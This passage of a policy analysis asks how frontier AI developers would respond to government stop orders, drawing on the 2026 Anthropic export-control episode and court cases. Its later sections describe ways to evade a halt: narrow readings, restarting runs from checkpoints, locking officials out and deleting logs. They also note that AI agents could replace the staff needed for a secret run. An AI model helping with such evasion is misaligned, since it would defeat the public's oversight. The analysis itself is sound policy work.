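The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had permission to release Fable 5. The company says the government explicitly approved the release, although a source close to the company said only that it had given notice several times and heard no objection. Officials said Anthropic had failed to honor the voluntary executive order of 2 June, but thezvi notes that the testing process the order called for did not exist yet. Anthropic's complaint about the process is therefore convincing. An urgent order may have to come at short notice, but officials could still have described the threat when they set the 90-minute deadline.

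### How access came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British users, and the administration refused.

The controls came off in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time.
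- On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, about two and a half weeks after withdrawing it.

The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

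The classifier cannot have been the only reason for the settlement. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, so the restriction to approved users must have mattered more for that model. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint testing. Officials published no list of conditions, and Axios could not establish how the company had met their concerns, so another developer in the same position would know roughly what Anthropic gave but not how much of it was necessary.

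### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The administration had reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release while officials looked into security concerns. The company complied under protest, according to Perez, and released the model to the public around 9 July. It called such government reviews unsustainable.

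No order or license requirement backed the request. Perez traces the government's influence to the developers' voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary any such review is when export controls may follow a refusal. The order that took Anthropic's models offline was only two weeks old at the time.

Delaying a release is easier than withdrawing a model, because no customer loses something they already depend on. It also does less, since the request, as reported, concerned who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6, and the company's own staff and agents could keep using it.

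### What kept running

The June order shows that a developer can end outside access to a hosted model within hours if it cooperates and controls the servers. Anthropic took about a fifth of the 24 hours that the order in the test case allows. Anthropic later had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so the withdrawal covered those too. The public timeline does not show when each provider cut off access.

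The order did not mention a training run. If the Commerce Department sent the same letter about the unfinished model in the test case, the developer would have to keep foreign staff away from it, but American engineers could continue training on both campuses. The letter also let Anthropic keep the weights. The company would have needed a license to send them abroad, but it did not have to seal them, and it was able to bring Fable 5 back the day after the controls ended.

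There is no public record of an official checking the servers. Fable 5's many users could tell that public access had ended, but they could not tell whether internal use had also ended.

American customers lost Fable 5 even though the order did not bar them from it. Anthropic had given an older model, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organizations, including the US government, and some of them kept access (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it, while the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly lost access (heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*). An order that names particular model versions can leave a similar model in use.

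Whether Anthropic's American staff kept using the two models is unknown. The company's statement refers to "customers" and "all users", and *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) describes customers losing access. Neither mentions employees who were US citizens, and the letter did not bar them. Anthropic had not commented on its foreign employees' access either, according to Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out*. The letter of 26 June specifically allowed those employees to use Mythos 5, so they had probably been locked out until then.

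Someone almost certainly ran Fable 5 during the suspension, because Anthropic measured how well the new classifier worked, and CAISI tested it, before the public had the model back. That work was part of the repair, so it is weak evidence of whether American staff also used the models for their ordinary jobs. A similar letter would do little about the internal agents in the test case, because an agent has no nationality and any American employee could start one.

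## Whether developers would comply, contest or evade

In June, Anthropic let an informal deadline pass, obeyed a formal letter the same night, and then negotiated with the department that had sent it. The company believed throughout that the order was mistaken, so a developer's opinion of an order is a poor predictor of how it will respond.

A developer complies if it halts what the order covers by the deadline. It contests if it asks the agency or a court to suspend or cancel the order. It evades if it claims to have stopped while the computation, or a copy of the model, continues elsewhere. Companies often mix these responses, and some mixtures would be harder for officials to handle than outright refusal.

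| Response | What the developer does | When it would make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Halts everything the order covers | The halt is short, rivals must stop too, or the company shares the officials' worry |
| Compliance under protest | Halts, then sues or negotiates | Defiance is expensive but the order looks weak in law |
| Narrow reading | Halts only what the text names | The order is vague about checkpoints, older models or smaller runs |
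| Delay | Asks for clarification and extensions | A few more days would finish something valuable |
| Open refusal | Continues until a judge rules | The company expects to win soon, or the penalties start late |
| Evasion | Continues in secret | Few people need to know, and detection looks unlikely |

### What defiance would cost

Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. If that figure is right, the maximum fine of $20 million a day under H.R. 9917 would equal about a tenth of the company's daily revenue.

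The fine is better compared with the cost of obeying than with the developer's revenue, because a halt to a training run leaves existing products on sale. In the test case, the idle accelerators cost $4.8 million a day and the lost work of the internal agents about $4 million, so the fine is more than twice the direct cost of obeying.

Delaying the new model could cost more than either. If the developer earned as much as OpenAI reportedly does and expected the model to raise its revenue by 10 percent, each day of delay would postpone about $19 million in sales. Obeying the order would then cost about $28 million a day, while defying it would cost $20 million. The two costs would be equal if the model added about 6 percent to revenue. The real threshold is higher because sales are not profit, but a developer that expected a large enough increase might choose to pay the fine and keep training.

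The procedure for imposing the fine weakens it further. Under the House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good faith and whether it had disclosed the violation itself. A developer that continued the test-case run from day 48 to its planned end on day 60 would owe at most $240 million and would probably have the finished model before it had to pay.

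H.R. 9917 also contains no criminal penalties. The June letter threatened them, and a willful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the improvised order carried a heavier penalty than the bill written for the purpose. The bill would let the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue. If a judge then ordered the company to comply, further defiance would be contempt of court, for which judges can impose rising fines or jail executives.

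Yahoo's dispute with the government over surveillance shows how the threat of rising fines can push a company to comply. In 2007 the government directed Yahoo to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without individual warrants, and Yahoo refused. The secret court that oversees such surveillance ordered it to comply in April 2008. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $26 million over the first four weeks and $420 million over the next four. Yahoo began complying in May, while its appeal was still pending, and lost the appeal in August. If the $20 million fine doubled every week, it would pass OpenAI's reported daily revenue in the fifth week.

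The government can also hurt a developer by refusing to buy from it. When the Trump administration banned federal use of Anthropic's models early in 2026, the company argued that it could lose billions in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). A loss of $1 billion would equal 50 days of the maximum fine.

### What developers say they would accept

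Anthropic has gone further than most companies in asking for government power over its own products. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing, and Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought more aggressive regulation might be needed later. The same month the company suggested that frontier developers slow or pause their work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI*. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* asked the whole industry to slow down, and AI company employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

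After such statements, Anthropic would find it embarrassing to defy a stop order, but it has not promised to obey every such order. PYMNTS reports that the company wants governments to be able to shut down AI systems that act outside their developers' control, but the run in the test case is under its developer's control.

The draft AEGIS Act, which Anthropic's representatives took to Congress in the autumn, gives a better idea of the kind of order the company would accept. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. No other agency or official could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. The developer would therefore argue its case before the halt instead of after it, and that could be hard to do within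 a 24-hour deadline. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would also override certain state laws. This is consistent with Anthropic's position in June that states should keep full authority only in the absence of a strong federal law. Anthropic (2026) had written its framework mainly for the federal government and encouraged other jurisdictions to adapt it. OpenAI expressed a similar preference in its June blueprint, which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write several state safety laws into federal law, then bar states from making their own, and would strengthen CAISI. Both companies would probably contest a Californian stop order more readily than a federal one, since they could argue in court that a state lacks the authority to decide the matter.

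These positions also serve the companies' interests. A single federal regulator is cheaper to deal with than fifty states, and a rule that binds every developer hurts Anthropic less than holding back alone. The companies took their positions when the cost was hypothetical, so their conduct in 2026 is better evidence of how they would respond to a stop order. Both halted some of their own training after incidents, at considerable expense, but they chose what to stop and when to resume, which a stop order would not let them do.

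### How fast a court could suspend an order

A company that sues over an agency's order normally has to obey it in the meantime, unless a judge suspends it. A district judge can do so within hours in an extreme case, through a temporary restraining order, and an appeals court can freeze an order for a few days while it reads the papers. Judges ask four questions:

- Is the company likely to win?
- Will it suffer harm that money cannot repair later?
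- Would a suspension harm others?
- What does the public interest require?

The developer in the test case could argue that it would lose its lead over competitors and could never recover its losses from the government. Officials would answer that the danger to the public outweighs both. If they had credible evidence of danger, few judges would want to let the run restart overnight based only on what the developer's engineers said.

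H.R. 9917 does not say whether the federal appeals court in Washington could suspend an order while it heard a challenge, though courts normally have that power. California's report of November 2026 proposes to settle the question for state orders. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports that an order would remain in force during the company's appeal. The company could then not delay the order by suing, but a mistaken order would be expensive. A two-month appeal would cost the test-case developer about $290 million in idle accelerators.

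When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the revocation takes effect at once. The holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim that there is an emergency, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, must decide within five days. H.R. 9917 sets the same two deadlines for a company's petition, but the Secretary who issued the order would decide it. Giving that decision to an independent board would make a fast order easier to defend in court without delaying it.

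A developer would probably bring four claims:

- **Authority.** The agency lacks the power it claims. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading, which is a serious problem for any stop order based on export controls or electricity law.
- **Due process.** The agency gave no proper notice or hearing. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous strip mining immediately, because the mine operator could get a prompt hearing afterward. A stop order with a similarly quick review would probably survive this claim.
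- **Speech.** Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but halting a computation is a long way from censoring a publication. The claim is much stronger if officials singled out a company that had criticized them.
- **Reasons.** The agency acted without adequate evidence, or for a purpose it did not admit.

### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic has already brought all four claims in its dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company would not let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department insisted that it should decide what the models could safely do.

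On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March, 23 days after the formal designation, Judge Rita Lin granted an injunction. She called the designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She also thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech and denied it due process (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

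The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred the agencies and anyone acting with them from enforcing the measures, but Lin delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal. In August she ruled for Anthropic again, this time on the merits. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the administrative record behind the measures "slim".

The department had also designated Anthropic under a separate procurement statute, so the challenge to that designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the government. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation and held that the government did not have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The judges also rejected the speech and due process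 claims. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court was satisfied that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

In the law firm's summary, the government "only had to win once". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the ruling could let the government use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

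Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

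Neither designation was a stop order. The government was refusing to buy a product, and courts usually give it more latitude over that than over shutting down a private company's computers. A judge might therefore be more skeptical of a stop order than the appeals court was here. The timing is more directly relevant, because a company with a strong case and experienced lawyers waited 23 days for an injunction and another week for it to take effect. In the test case, 30 days of idle accelerators would cost $144 million. Officials could also base a stop order on two statutes, as the department did, so that the developer had to defeat both.

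### Apple's refusal

Apple had already given investigators the data it held when it fought a 2016 order to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The order gave the company five business days to object, and Apple did not have to comply while it contested the order. It argued that the old statute behind the order did not authorize such a demand and that forcing engineers to write code was compelled speech.

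A stop order would require much less creative work than the order Apple contested. A developer's engineers halt jobs every day, so the developer could hardly call stopping one an unreasonable burden. Apple's arguments would help the developer more if officials also demanded something new, such as software that let them monitor its clusters.

### Obeying in part

A developer that wanted to resist would probably prefer to read the order narrowly, because it wouldn't have to lie. If an order named only a training run, the developer could start a "new" run from the same checkpoint, use the accelerators for more RL training of its previous model, or train a smaller model on the unfinished one's outputs. The June letter left a similar older model in use. These workarounds would be harder if the order listed the accelerators, the checkpoints and any model made from them.

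Developers could also delay while appearing to cooperate. In 2013 a court ordered Ladar Levison, the owner of a small encrypted email service called Lavabit, to hand over the keys that protected all of his users' messages. He delivered them as an 11-page printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy, which he did two days later, and he then closed the service. An AI developer could similarly hand over petabytes of unindexed logs. The fine worked quickly against a small business, but the same amount would be tiny to a frontier developer.

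### Evading in secret

Large companies have sometimes obstructed official searches. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that staff at Uber's headquarters had locked or logged off computers in its foreign offices during raids at least two dozen times in 2015 and 2016. When tax investigators arrived at the Montreal office with a warrant in May 2015, staff in San Francisco logged off its computers. Uber said that its procedures protected company and customer data and that it cooperated with valid searches. A few people with remote access could similarly lock officers out of the computers at a data center, or delete the logs.

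Continuing the training run is a much larger conspiracy. Suppose that finishing the test-case run in secret, on 10,000 accelerators over four months, took 50 people, and that each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it during that time. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one reported it would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40 percent

With 200 people, the risk would be 87 percent. Suppliers would add to it, since a cloud provider would bill about $480,000 a day. Anthropic and OpenAI also give outside evaluators limited internal access.

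However, people in the same company do not decide independently. Volkswagen's engineers put software that cheated emissions tests into its diesel cars for years. Outside researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road in 2014, which led to the investigation that exposed the cheating. Staff at an AI company may also side with their employer. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Many of them had shares that would have lost value, as employees' shares would under a long stop order.

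Personal liability is probably a stronger deterrent than corporate fines, because individuals can go to prison. Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries a sentence of up to 20 years. In 2017 a judge sentenced a Volkswagen manager to seven years for his role in the company's emissions fraud. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by concealing a data breach, and he received three years' probation. An engineer who might follow an executive's instructions in a contract dispute would have good reason to hesitate if told to break the seal on a checkpoint.

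One employee with one server could secretly use a finished model, so officials should expect developers to comply better with an order to stop a training run than with an order to stop using AI agents internally.

### Who expects cooperation

The Trump administration's voluntary accord with six companies relies on developers to police themselves. Gavin Newsom compares this to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). His advisers planned for both compliance and refusal. According to Al Bayan, the company would have the first duty to contain a problem, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* likewise describes the shutdown power as meant for companies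 that refuse.

Some supporters of H.R. 9917 worry more about whether developers can shut down a system than whether they would. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or escapes control. OpenAI's experience in September supports his concern, because its automatic stop failed even though the company wanted the run to end.

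Public opinion would favor compliance. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of US adults said AI development should be paused, and six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. A developer that openly defied an order would be going against the views of many of its own customers. This would matter less if the order appeared political.

Based on the evidence from 2026, a developer given a formal order backed by criminal penalties would most likely halt quickly, interpret anything unclear in the order narrowly, and sue or negotiate within days. An informal request or a modest fine would probably achieve less. Anthropic's behavior in June is the best support for this, but that order did not restrict its training runs.

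### What would change the odds

If an order covers only one company, that company loses ground to its competitors every day it is idle, which gives it a reason to resist. An order to all developers at once would remove most of that disadvantage and give each company an interest in reporting any rival that cheated. Amodei has asked for coordination on pace across the industry.

A developer that believes an order is mistaken will probably obey it and sue. If it believes that officials are punishing it, it has a stronger case and less reason to negotiate. Seventeen former national security officials made that accusation about the Defense Department's designation in an October court filing, writing that "conclusion first and justification later is the hallmark of pretext" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). California's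 attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week the state published its shutdown proposal. OpenAI could argue that any stop order issued during that case was a tactic in the lawsuit. Officials can reduce the suspicion by writing down their evidence before they act and having people outside the dispute sign the order.

Heavy reliance on internal AI agents makes a developer less likely to comply, for two reasons. A halt does more damage to the developer, because agents write much of its code. Agents could also do the work of many of the people needed for a secret run. If they reduced the 50 participants in the earlier example to 10, the chance that at least one would report the run would fall from 40 to about 10 percent. An order that stopped the training run but left the agents running would therefore be easier to evade.
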